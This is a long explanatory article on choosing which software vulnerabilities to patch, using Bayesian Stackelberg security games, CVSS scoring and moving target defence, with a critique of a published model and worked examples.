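# Choosing which software vulnerabilities to patch: a Bayesian security game with attacker types and a limited patching budget

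## The patching problem and the game theory it needs

Vulnerability prioritisation means deciding which known flaws in an organisation's software to fix first when there is no time to fix them all. Security teams commonly sort the flaws by a severity score and start at the top. In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Vadlamudi, Sengupta and colleagues (2016) proposed treating the decision as a game between a defender, who chooses what software to run and what to repair, and several types of attacker, who look for the best opening that remains. This approach uses game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose.

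### Many flaws and a small budget

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker read or alter information without permission, or take a service offline. A publicly recorded flaw has a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, and practitioners call the flaw itself "a CVE". An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw.

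According to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026), any weakness that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability qualifies for a CVE, so an ordinary bug fix in the Linux kernel can produce one. The kernel's maintainers published 432 in two days in July 2026. Across all software, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German trade article. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching code with AI tools.

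Repair is much slower. Before this surge, the median firm closed about 15% of its open vulnerabilities a month, according to the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8*, which used data from 500 firms. Even flaws that attackers are known to exploit often stay open. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. In 2025, the more than 13,000 organisations that Verizon studied fully fixed 26% of the catalog's entries, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full patch was 43 days, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

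So a team works under a patching budget, which may limit the number of vulnerabilities it can fix, *k*, or the total staff hours and downtime it can spend fixing them. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at Akamai, has suggested avoiding the choice by updating whole fleets of machines every week instead of reviewing kernel flaws one at a time. Schaumann grants that this would be hard for large organisations with long testing processes and contractual obligations, which therefore still have to choose which vulnerabilities to patch.

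### What a fix is worth

Teams usually rank vulnerabilities by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by its impact and ease of exploitation. Ranking by score can still leave a long list. Microsoft's October 2026 release carried 1,415 advisories, 85 of them rated critical, and attackers had exploited one, according to Cisco Talos figures reported by Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that teams also need data on exploitation, exposure and business impact. Similarly, CISA's June 2026 directive to US federal agencies sets repair deadlines by four factors: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and how much control a successful attack gives. In the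 worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw.

These are better questions than how high a vulnerability's score is, but they still cover only one vulnerability at a time. A patch is worth only what the attacker loses by it, and an attacker who finds one vulnerability patched will try another.

A hypothetical system has three unpatched flaws. The defender loses 10 if A is exploited, 9 if B is and 6 if C is. Half of the likely attackers can exploit A and B, and the other half can exploit only C. Each attacker chooses the most damaging flaw they can exploit, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The defender can patch only one flaw. Patching A, the most severe, sends the first group to B and reduces the expected loss only to 7.5. Patching C, the least severe, reduces it to 5.

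With a budget of two fixes, the best choice is to patch A and B, which leaves a loss of 3. Patching C with A leaves 4.5, and C with B leaves 5. So C, the best single fix, is not in the best pair. No ranked list can give the right answer for both budgets, whether it uses CVSS or any other score, because the top item of a list is always among its top two.

The residual loss is the loss that remains after the defender applies fixes and attackers adjust to them. The defender wants to minimize this loss, and computing it requires predicting how attackers will adjust.

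The defender may be able to change the system's configuration as well as patch it. A configuration is one working combination of technologies on which a system can run. A web application that exists in both Python and PHP versions, and works with either a MySQL or a PostgreSQL database, has four. A flaw in MySQL threatens only the two that use MySQL. Moving target defence takes advantage of this by switching the system between configurations over time, so that what an attacker learned yesterday may no longer apply. Vadlamudi and colleagues advise first fixing the flaws that the best switching plan fails to mask, which makes the value of a patch depend on how often the system runs the software it repairs.

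### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of options for each player (called strategies), and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A game with two players and a few strategies fits in a table. The table below shows a standard example that Conitzer (2016) works through in detail in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. One player picks the row and the other picks the column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

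| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A best response is the option that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The row player's best response is U whether the column player picks L (a payoff of 1 instead of 0) or R (3 instead of 2). The column player's best response is L if the row player picks U and R if the row player picks D.

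A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. When both players move at the same time, the only equilibrium here is U with L, where each player gets 1. The row player would prefer D with R, which pays them 2 and still pays the column player 1. They cannot reach that outcome because a row player who expects R will choose U to get 3, and the column player, knowing this, will choose L.

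Players may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Payoffs then become averages. In security, a fixed choice is often a poor one. Suppose a defender has two configurations, each with one flaw, and the flaws are equally damaging. An attacker can prepare for only one configuration. If the defender always runs the same one, the attacker prepares for it and succeeds every time. If the defender picks between the two at random with equal probability, the prepared attack fails half the time.

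### Moving first

The table gives a different result if the row player moves first and the column player sees the move. If the row player commits to D, the column player's best response is R, and the row player gets 2 instead of 1. The commitment has to be binding. The column player would not believe a promise to play D, since the row player would gain by switching back to U at the last moment.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower observes and responds. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who, according to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), changed Cournot's model of firms choosing quantities simultaneously so that they choose in sequence.

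The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose the row player announces U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51. The column player gets 0.51 from R and 0.49 from L, so picks R. The row player's average payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This average approaches 2.5 as the probabilities approach 0.5.

At exactly even odds, the column player is indifferent because L and R both give a payoff of 0.5. The leader gets 2.5 if the reply is R but only 0.5 if it is L. Without a rule for ties, there may therefore be no best commitment, because any commitment could be slightly improved. The usual convention is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to the best available mix and the follower plays a best response, breaking ties in the leader's favor.

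The assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor seems unrealistic but does little harm, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. A defender can generally change the probabilities very slightly, so that the attacker strictly prefers the response the defender wants, and lose almost nothing. The convention makes the optimum well defined.

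The attacker should be the follower because the defender has to put the system online first. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017) built a web application that switches between configurations. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense*, they point out that attackers can explore a deployed service at leisure. There are only a few configurations, so an attacker who watches enough switches can estimate how often each one runs. It is therefore safest to assume that the attacker knows these probabilities.

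Committing to a mixed strategy helps only when the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome. Conitzer stresses that this is different from randomly picking a fixed strategy to commit to. In that case the follower sees the chosen strategy before replying, and the row player in the table can never average more than 2. The same holds for a moving target defense. If an attacker can identify the running configuration and strike before the next switch, the defender has in effect made a series of fixed commitments, and the randomness gives no benefit.

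### Does the attacker really watch?

Korzhyk and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an attacker does not observe the defender's strategy before acting. Surveillance costs money, some defences are hard to see (they mention undercover officers), and some attackers will not bother to look. A simultaneous game may be a better model of such attackers, and it can recommend a different strategy from the leader-follower game, as the table above shows.

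There are still reasons to lean towards the Stackelberg model. One is that the attacker needs to know less. An attacker who observes the defender's mix needs only that mix and their own payoffs to respond well. In the simultaneous game, the attacker has to infer the mix from the defender's payoffs, which outsiders rarely know. Another reason is that, at least under the tie-breaking convention, the defender's payoff from committing is at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium, because the defender could always commit to a Nash strategy.

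The dispute disappears in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, because the Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide. Few real security problems are zero-sum, because attackers care about things that matter little to the defender, such as the cost of mounting an attack. Korzhyk and colleagues therefore study a wider class of games, in which a defender spreads a limited number of guards over a set of targets. They prove that if a defender who can guard a group of targets can also guard only part of the group, every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can commit to one whether or not the attacker can observe it.

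There are two obstacles to applying this result to software. First, the theorem's condition fails, because switching to PostgreSQL puts every MySQL flaw out of reach at once, and the defender can't hide only some of them. Second, the theorem assumes that the attacker hits only one target. When Korzhyk and colleagues let the attacker hit several at once, the Stackelberg strategy often stopped being a Nash strategy.

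### Attackers of unknown kind

So far we have assumed that the defender knows who the attacker is. In practice, a web shop may face a teenager with downloaded tools, a criminal gang or a database specialist, without knowing in advance which. Game theorists call this a game of incomplete information because a player does not know the other players' payoffs or options.

John Harsanyi developed the standard way to model uncertainty about an opponent in the late 1960s. Each player whom others are uncertain about has a set of possible types, and a type fixes that player's options and payoffs. The type is drawn at random at the start of the game, from probabilities that all the players know, and only that player learns the result. The other players can then average over the possible types to calculate their expected payoffs. This model is called a Bayesian game, and the probabilities are called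 the prior.

In the patching problem the defender has one type and the attacker has several. Each attacker type has an arsenal, the set of vulnerabilities it is able to exploit. In the invented example above there were two types with a prior of one half each, one with the arsenal {A, B} and the other with {C}. The defender must choose one strategy to use against all types, while each type responds separately with whatever suits it. Write *x* for the defender's mix of configurations, *P*(*t*) for the prior probability of type *t*, and *a*(*t*, *x*) for that type's best attack against *x*. The defender then picks the *x* that maximises

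sum over all types *t* of *P*(*t*) × (defender's payoff when *x* meets the attack *a*(*t*, *x*)).

The weak spot is *P*(*t*). Sengupta and colleagues have a domain expert supply it, and they say it is a strong assumption that anyone can specify these probabilities accurately.

### Deleting an attack or covering a target

A patch can enter such a game in two ways, and it is easy to slide between them.

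A patch can remove a vulnerability from every attacker type's arsenal before play begins, so each type chooses from the attacks that are left. Sengupta and colleagues model fixes this way, removing a set of *k* vulnerabilities and solving the game again to see how much the defender gains. The set with the largest gain is the *k*-critical set.

As long as the defender keeps the same mix of configurations, losing an option never helps the attacker. But removing one of the attacker's options can hurt the defender when the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites. Suppose an attacker values an easy attack at 5 and a laborious one at 4, while the defender loses 2 from the easy attack and 8 from the laborious one. If the defender blocks only the easy attack, the attacker switches to the laborious one, and the defender's loss rises from 2 to 8. With only one fix available, a sensible defender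 would block the laborious attack or leave both open.

The other way is to cover a target with a defensive resource, as police do when they send a dog patrol to an airport terminal. The target stays on the attacker's menu, but attacking it pays less. In the games of Korzhyk and colleagues each target has a covered and an uncovered payoff for each side, and covering always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. If the defender covers a target with probability *c*, the attacker's average payoff there is

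*c* × (covered payoff) + (1 − *c*) × (uncovered payoff).

A target's coverage is therefore a probability. For example, a defender might have two patrol plans, one guarding targets 1 and 2 and the other guarding targets 2 and 3, and toss a coin each day to choose between them. This covers targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

Unlike patrols, installed patches do not move. A patch that everyone can see fully covers the flaw, and attacking that flaw is then no better for the attacker than not attacking, so the patch is equivalent to deleting the flaw from the game. But if the attacker cannot tell which flaws the defender has patched, a flaw patched with probability *c* looks to them like a terminal patrolled with the same probability, and an attack on it may be wasted effort.

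## Turning vulnerability records into a game

The game needs a list of flaws and, for each one, a payoff for each side. Sengupta and colleagues get these from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. The NVD lists CVEs, many with a CVSS score and the affected products. A program can read those fields, so nobody has to judge hundreds of flaws by hand. Experts still have to describe the likely attackers and decide how many years of records to use.

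The defender chooses among the four configurations already described, which pair Python or PHP with MySQL or PostgreSQL. Few organisations keep four working versions of one application, so the team also wrote a tool that converts an application from one language or database to the other.

Each attacker type either exploits one CVE from its arsenal or does not attack. It knows how likely the defender is to use each configuration, but not which one is running.

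### How CVSS scores a flaw

The payoffs come from version 2 of CVSS, in which an analyst grades each flaw on six metrics (Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, 2007). Three metrics describe what an attacker needs in order to use the flaw, and three describe the damage. NIST's *CVSS v2.0 Equations* assigns each grade a numerical weight, as follows.

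| Metric | Grades and weights |
|---|---|
| Access vector (where the attacker must be) | on the machine itself 0.395; on a neighbouring network 0.646; anywhere on the network 1.0 |
| Access complexity (special conditions needed) | high 0.35; medium 0.61; low 0.71 |
| Authentication (logins needed) | several 0.45; one 0.56; none 0.704 |
| Loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability (a separate grade for each) | none 0; partial 0.275; complete 0.660 |

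Three formulas combine the weights:

Exploitability = 20 × access vector × access complexity × authentication

Impact = 10.41 × (1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability))

Base score = (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5) × 1.176, rounded to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, so is the base score. The base score is the number that people usually mean by "the CVSS score".

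CVE-2014-0185 is a good example because it plays a large part in the results of Sengupta and colleagues. According to NIST's *CVE-2014-0185 Detail*, the flaw is in a PHP component that runs PHP code for a web server. The component exchanges data with other programs on the same machine through a special file called a socket, which it let every user of the machine read and write. Someone with an account on the server could send the component a crafted request and gain privileges. NIST's analysts rated the flaw as needing local access but no further login, having low complexity, and causing a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

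Exploitability = 20 × 0.395 × 0.71 × 0.704 = 3.949

Impact = 10.41 × (1 − 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34) = 10.001

Base score = (0.6 × 10.001 + 0.4 × 3.949 − 1.5) × 1.176 = 7.150

The base score barely rounds up to 7.2, which matches NIST's record. The vulnerability tracker Intruder (2014) lists the same sub-scores, 10 for impact and 3.9 for exploitability.

### Payoffs

If the running configuration contains the flaw the attacker chose, the attack succeeds. The attacker gains the flaw's base score, and the defender loses the flaw's impact score. If the configuration does not contain the flaw, or the attacker does not attack, both get zero.

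The table below applies this to CVE-2014-0185 and two other flaws from the paper's results. CERT.hr, Croatia's national computer emergency team, gives a MySQL flaw a base score of 4.1 in *CVE-2016-3477* (2016) and a PostgreSQL flaw a base score of 4.6 in *CVE-2014-0067* (2014). Both have an impact score of 6.4. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| Configuration | CVE-2014-0185 (PHP) | CVE-2016-3477 (MySQL) | CVE-2014-0067 (PostgreSQL) | No attack |
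|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, MySQL | −10, 7.2 | −6.4, 4.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Python, MySQL | 0, 0 | −6.4, 4.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| PHP, PostgreSQL | −10, 7.2 | 0, 0 | −6.4, 4.6 | 0, 0 |
| Python, PostgreSQL | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −6.4, 4.6 | 0, 0 |

If the defender runs each configuration a quarter of the time, PHP is running half the time. An attacker who uses CVE-2014-0185 expects to gain 0.5 × 7.2 = 3.6, and the defender expects to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5.

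The game is not zero-sum because the attacker's payoff includes exploitability and the defender's does not. A fix can therefore leave the defender worse off, as in the previous section, even with ordinary CVSS numbers. Suppose PHP has another flaw that anyone on the internet can use without logging in and that causes a partial loss of all three properties. Its impact is 6.4, its exploitability is 10.0 and its base score is 7.5. An attacker who can use both PHP flaws prefers this one because CVE-2014-0185 has a base score of 7.2. A defender who ranks by CVSS score would patch it first, the attacker would switch to CVE-2014-0185, and the defender's loss from a successful attack would rise from 6.4 to 10.

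### Attacker types and their arsenals

Sengupta and colleagues describe each attacker type by a name, a probability, and a skill level from 0 to 10 in each technology the type knows. They considered measuring skill by kind of attack, such as buffer overflows, but thought measuring it by technology was more realistic for web applications. Their test uses three attacker types.

| Type | Skill levels | Probability | CVEs in arsenal |
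|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie (a novice using other people's tools) | PHP 4, MySQL 4 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Database hacker | MySQL 10, PostgreSQL 8 | 0.35 | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | Python 4, PHP 6, MySQL 5 | 0.50 | 48 |

A program fills the arsenals. It goes through the NVD's records for a chosen period and gives a CVE to an attacker type if the flaw meets two conditions:

- The flaw affects at least one technology that the type knows.
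- The flaw's exploitability score is no higher than the type's skill in that technology.

The team's 2016 report on the same model does not explain which skill counts when a flaw affects two technologies that the attacker knows. The 2017 version requires the attacker to have enough skill in both. This is a little odd, because the mainstream hacker, whose Python skill is only 4, cannot attack a flaw with a score of 5 that affects both Python and PHP, even though they have enough skill to attack it in PHP alone.

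The records run from January 2013 to August 2016. The three arsenals hold 351 entries but only 287 distinct CVEs, because attacker types share some. The database hacker has 269 of the 287. With a skill of 10 in MySQL and 8 in PostgreSQL, this type can use every database flaw that the other two can. The remaining 18 must therefore be flaws in PHP or Python that affect neither database, a small number for the half of the application that faces the public.

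Sengupta and colleagues leave out older CVEs because updated software no longer contains them or because developers already know how to avoid them. But their rule matches CVEs to technologies without checking versions. NIST's record for CVE-2014-0185, from May 2014, lists PHP 5.4.28 and 5.5.12 as the first safe releases in their series. A team that kept PHP up to date would have removed the flaw long before August 2016. Anyone applying the method to a live system should check that the installed version is affected before including a CVE in the game.

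### The skill rule runs backwards

The rule makes sense only if a high exploitability score means a difficult attack. Sengupta and colleagues explicitly interpret the score this way ("higher is tougher"), but in CVSS version 2 a higher score means an easier attack.

The weights already show this, since attacking from anywhere on the network has a higher weight than needing access to the machine, and needing no login has a higher weight than needing several. Mell and colleagues explain that the score increases when the attacker can be farther away, the attack is simpler and fewer logins are needed. In one of their examples, a 2002 flaw in the Apache web server has the maximum exploitability of 10.0, and any internet user could trigger it with a crafted message. In another, a flaw in the NOD32 antivirus program has an exploitability of 1.9. To use it, an attacker needed an account on the machine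 and then had to wait for another user to scan a particular folder.

The paper is also inconsistent in how it uses the exploitability score. To justify the attacker's payoff, Sengupta and colleagues argue that when two flaws have the same impact, the one that is easier to exploit should be worth more to the attacker. The base score achieves this only because a higher exploitability score means a flaw is easier to exploit. The payoffs therefore use the score correctly, but the arsenals reverse it.

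Every flaw that requires access to the machine itself has an exploitability of 3.9 or less, whatever its other grades. A script kiddie with skill 4 therefore receives all of these flaws in PHP and MySQL, including the hardest to exploit. A flaw that anyone can use over the internet, with no login and no special conditions, scores 10.0, so only a type with skill 10 receives it. No type has more than 6 in PHP or 4 in Python. The easiest remote attacks on both languages are therefore left out of the game, which probably explains why only 18 language flaws remain.

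CVE-2016-3477 is a good test of the rule. In the paper's results, the script kiddie attacks this flaw when the defender uses uniform random switching. NIST's *CVE-2016-3477 Detail* quotes the vendor, Oracle, calling it a "difficult to exploit vulnerability" that requires a login on the machine where MySQL runs. Its exploitability score is 2.7, and the script kiddie, as a novice, should be the least likely attacker to have it.

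The simplest correction is to define difficulty as 10 minus exploitability and to require that

10 − exploitability ≤ skill.

The script kiddie can then use PHP and MySQL flaws that score 6 or more. The mainstream hacker can use flaws that score at least 4 in PHP, 5 in MySQL and 6 in Python. The database hacker can still use every MySQL flaw, and now every PostgreSQL flaw that scores 2 or more.

| Flaw | Exploitability | Who can use it under the published rule | Who can use it under the corrected rule |
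|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2014-0185 (PHP) | 3.9 | script kiddie, mainstream hacker | nobody |
| CVE-2016-3477 (MySQL) | 2.7 | all three types | database hacker |
| CVE-2014-0067 (PostgreSQL) | 3.9 | database hacker | database hacker |
| A remote PHP flaw needing no login or special conditions | 10.0 | nobody | script kiddie, mainstream hacker |

### What the correction does to the reported results

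Both the script kiddie and the mainstream hacker attack CVE-2014-0185 when the defender uses the mix of configurations that the paper recommends. In the paper's analysis, patching this flaw also helps the defender more than patching any other single flaw. Under the corrected rule, no attacker type can use it, so patching it would not help the defender.

The mainstream hacker just misses CVE-2014-0185, which has an exploitability score of 3.9 when they need 4.0, and a slightly different way of converting scores into difficulty would let them use it. The script kiddie is far from being able to use it. Under the published rule, the script kiddie ended up with this flaw almost automatically, because an attacker limited to flaws with an exploitability of 4 or less can reach a base score of at most 7.2, which is this flaw's score.

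The correction could raise or lower the defender's total loss, because weak attackers lose the local flaws, some of which have the maximum impact, and gain remote ones whose impact depends on the individual records. It could also change the best mix of configurations. Finding out would require rebuilding the arsenals and solving the game again. Until then, the vulnerabilities and losses the paper reports illustrate how the method works, but a security team should not use them as advice on what to patch.

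Separately, even with the published arsenals, the expected loss that Sengupta and colleagues report does not match the attacks they describe. They report 3.25 for their recommended mix, which always runs PostgreSQL and runs PHP half the time. The script kiddie and the mainstream hacker, with a combined probability of 0.65, attack the PHP flaw and contribute 0.65 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.25, the whole reported figure. But the paper also has the database hacker attacking CVE-2014-0067, a flaw in PostgreSQL, which is always running. With an impact of 6.4, this should add 0.35 × 6.4 = 2.24, for a total of 5.49, which is worse than the loss of 5 reported for uniform random switching.

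The figure for uniform random switching does not fit the records either. PHP and MySQL each run half the time under that policy, so the script kiddie would expect 3.6 from CVE-2014-0185 and only about 2.1 from CVE-2016-3477, but in the paper they choose CVE-2016-3477. The defender would lose 5 if every type's chosen attack had an impact of 10 and worked half the time. One possible explanation is that the NVD's analysts lowered the MySQL flaw's score after the team collected its data. CERT.hr's copy of that record shows an update in December 2019. If the score did change, anyone who repeats the experiment needs the records as they stood in August 2016.

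### What CVSS leaves out of the payoffs

Even with the right arsenals, a CVSS score is only a rough stand-in for what each side gains or loses. Mell and colleagues describe the base score as covering only the properties of a flaw that are the same everywhere. They provide separate "environmental" metrics for what differs between organisations, and expect each organisation to fill these in.

The value of the asset is the largest omission. A flaw that exposes every file has the same impact score on a bank's server as on a restaurant's. In the guide's Apache example the base score is 7.8, but the environmental score ranges from 0.0 to 9.2 depending on how much harm a successful attack could do and how many of the organisation's machines have the flaw. The base formula also weights the three kinds of loss equally. A complete outage with no leak has the same impact score, 6.9, as a complete leak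 with no outage, although a hospital would probably care more about the outage and a law firm about the leak.

This omission is fairly easy to fix, because the game works with any numbers the defender supplies. Mell and colleagues suggest multiplying the weight for confidentiality, integrity or availability by 0.5 if that property matters little to the organisation and by 1.51 if it matters a lot. A defender could put the adjusted impact into the payoff table and leave the attacker's payoffs unchanged.

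Impact scores also leave out some of the harm from web application flaws, because the guide tells analysts to count only direct harm to the machine that has the flaw. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in visitors' browsers, gets only a partial loss of integrity and an impact score of 2.9. Mell and colleagues acknowledge that the harm to users could be much greater. A company that would have to compensate those users should enter a larger loss.

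The attacker's costs are harder to include because exploitability describes the conditions of an attack, not the time or money needed to write or buy an exploit. Sengupta and colleagues treat every CVE as an available attack on the ground that each has an exploit. The CVSS guide, however, includes an optional metric with a grade for flaws that have no exploit code or only a theoretical exploit, and that grade lowers the score by 15%. An attacker who already has working code for a modest flaw may well prefer to use it rather than spend a month developing an exploit for a serious one.

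The general payoff formula includes a penalty for the attacker and a reward for the defender if the defender detects the attack or lures the attacker into a honeynet, a decoy system built with deliberate weaknesses. Sengupta and colleagues left the penalty and reward out of their experiments because detection and honeynets are hard to set up for web applications.

The paper lets every attacker type choose not to attack, for cases where the penalty for getting caught would be too high. The experiment leaves out these penalties, so no attacker has a reason to stay away. Any flaw an attacker can use has a positive expected payoff as long as the defender sometimes runs the software that contains it, while not attacking gives zero.

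A penalty for failed attacks might deter attackers. Suppose that attacking the wrong configuration always exposes the attacker, who then loses 8. If PHP runs half the time, the expected payoff from attacking CVE-2014-0185 is 0.5 × 7.2 − 0.5 × 8 = −0.4, so the attacker is better off doing nothing. The defender's expected loss from that flaw falls from 5 to zero without a patch. If real attackers fear detection, the published model therefore underestimates the benefit of switching configurations and can overestimate the benefit of patching.

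### The database since April 2026

The method depends on the NVD attaching products and scores to CVEs, which it no longer does for all of them. NIST (2026) announced in April 2026 that CVE submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. A backlog had been growing since early 2024.

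NIST calls adding details "enrichment", and since 15 April 2026 it has enriched only the CVEs that meet its priority criteria. The rest still appear in the database, labelled as lowest priority and not scheduled for immediate enrichment. NIST also moved backlogged CVEs published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, though it may enrich some of them later. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE, and NIST will do it if it has the staff.

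The program needs a CVE's product list to match it to a configuration, and its score to compare with an attacker's skill and to set the payoffs. A CVE missing either one is left out of the game, so the defender's calculation comes out as if the flaw had already been patched, even though attackers can still use it. As NIST falls further behind, more flaws are left out and the system looks safer than it is.

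The damage is smaller than one would expect from the raw numbers because NIST has always given priority to CVEs in the KEV catalog, so it still adds details for the flaws that attackers are known to use. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. This probably matters most to a defender with unusual software, because the criteria favour flaws that could affect many organisations.

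The source of the scores has changed too. NIST used to calculate its own severity score for every CVE, but it no longer routinely does so when the organisation that issued the CVE number, which may be the software's maker, has already supplied one. Scores from hundreds of issuers are likely to be less consistent than scores from one team. In this model, a small difference in score can decide whether a flaw enters an attacker's arsenal, as it did for the mainstream hacker and CVE-2014-0185.

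Some records describe flaws that do not exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reported that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, which had still reached the NVD. Even in a correctly built game, an invented remote flaw with a high score would enter the arsenal of every attacker type that knows the technology. Those attackers would prefer it to real flaws, and the defender would waste part of the patching budget on it. A defender can guard against this by confirming that each flaw exists before adding it to the game, at least for the few that most affect the result.

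Both US agencies involved are working on the data. In August 2026, NIST asked for public comments on modernising the NVD for AI-based vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE records (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). For now, a team building this game for its own systems would have to fill in many of the missing products and scores itself.

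## Finding the best mix of configurations when nothing more is patched

The value of a set of patches is the loss it prevents once both sides have adjusted to it, so a defender comparing several sets has to solve the game again for each one. In the simplest case, the defender patches nothing more and chooses only how often to run each configuration. Even then, the best mix depends on which flaws the attackers choose, which in turn depends on the mix.

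### Both sides in one program

Sengupta and colleagues deal with the circularity by solving for the defender's choice and every attacker type's reply together in a single mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and others can take any value in a range, and general-purpose software can solve it. They adapted the program from DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), which Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Playing Games for Security*. At the time, Los Angeles International Airport was testing a security scheduling system built on DOBSS.

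The program has three kinds of unknown:

- *x*(*c*) is the probability that the defender runs configuration *c*.
- *n*(*t*, *a*) is 1 if attacker type *t* chooses attack *a*, and 0 if not.
- *v*(*t*) is the expected gain that type *t* gets from its best attack.

The defender supplies the rest: the prior *P*(*t*), the defender's payoff *D*(*a*, *c*) when attack *a* meets configuration *c*, and the attacker's gain *G*(*a*, *c*). In the web application, a successful attack makes *D* minus the impact score and *G* the base score. The solver then maximises

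sum over all *t*, *a* and *c* of *P*(*t*) × *D*(*a*, *c*) × *x*(*c*) × *n*(*t*, *a*)

subject to three conditions:

1. The probabilities *x*(*c*) are not negative and add up to 1.
2. For each type *t*, exactly one *n*(*t*, *a*) is 1 and the others are 0.
3. For each type *t* and each attack *a* in its arsenal, 0 ≤ *v*(*t*) − (sum over *c* of *G*(*a*, *c*) × *x*(*c*)) ≤ (1 − *n*(*t*, *a*)) × *M*.

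Condition 3 makes the attackers respond optimally. Its left half requires *v*(*t*) to be at least as large as the expected gain from every attack available to that type. For the attack the type chooses, the right side is zero, so *v*(*t*) must equal the gain from that attack, which is therefore the best one available. For any other attack, the right side is *M*, a constant so large that the right half has no effect.

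Limiting each attacker type to a single attack does not change the optimal solution. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that if an attacker does best by randomising among several attacks, each of them must be equally good for the attacker, so the attacker can use any one of them. Among equally good attacks, the solver can select the one that hurts the defender least, which is the tie-breaking rule of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

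In the web application every gain lies between 0 and 10, so *M* = 10 is large enough. A smaller value could rule out legitimate mixes. A much larger one is risky because solvers accept numbers that are very nearly whole. If *M* is a million and the solver accepts 0.99999 as a 1, the right side of condition 3 is 10 instead of zero, and the solution could assign a type an attack that gains it nothing.

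### A case solved by hand

Suppose a defender can run an application in PHP or Python, and expects a thief with probability 0.6 and a vandal with probability 0.4. Each attacker knows one flaw in each language.

| | PHP flaw | Python flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief** (0.6) | gains 8, defender loses 10 | gains 4, defender loses 3 |
| **Vandal** (0.4) | gains 5, defender loses 6 | gains 5, defender loses 8 |

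Let *p* be the share of time that PHP runs. The thief expects 8*p* from the PHP flaw and 4(1 − *p*) from the Python flaw, so he prefers PHP once *p* exceeds 1/3. The vandal prefers PHP once *p* exceeds 1/2. These two thresholds divide the values of *p* into three ranges.

| Share of PHP | Thief attacks | Vandal attacks | Defender's expected loss | Lowest loss in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | Python | Python | 5(1 − *p*) | 3.33, at *p* = 1/3 |
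| 1/3 to 1/2 | PHP | Python | 3.2 + 2.8*p* | 4.13, at *p* = 1/3 |
| 1/2 to 1 | PHP | PHP | 8.4*p* | 4.20, at *p* = 1/2 |

The defender should run PHP a third of the time. At exactly that share, the thief is indifferent between the PHP and Python flaws, and the solver assigns them the Python flaw. A real defender would run PHP slightly less often to make sure the thief chooses Python. In the program, *v* is 2.67 for the thief and 3.33 for the vandal, and each type's variable for its Python flaw is 1.

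The best mix works by leading the thief, the more likely attacker, to target a flaw that causes the defender a loss of 3 instead of one that causes a loss of 10. Most attacks still succeed, because both attackers target Python, which runs two thirds of the time. The defender loses 4.2 with uniform random switching, 5 when always running Python, and 8.4 when always running PHP.

### One attacker type or many

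With a single attacker type, the problem reduces to a set of linear programs, which software solves quickly even when they are large. For each of the attacker's options, one linear program finds the defender's best mix among those that make that option the attacker's best. The best of these mixes is the optimum. A type with 269 attacks needs only 270 small linear programs, including one for not attacking.

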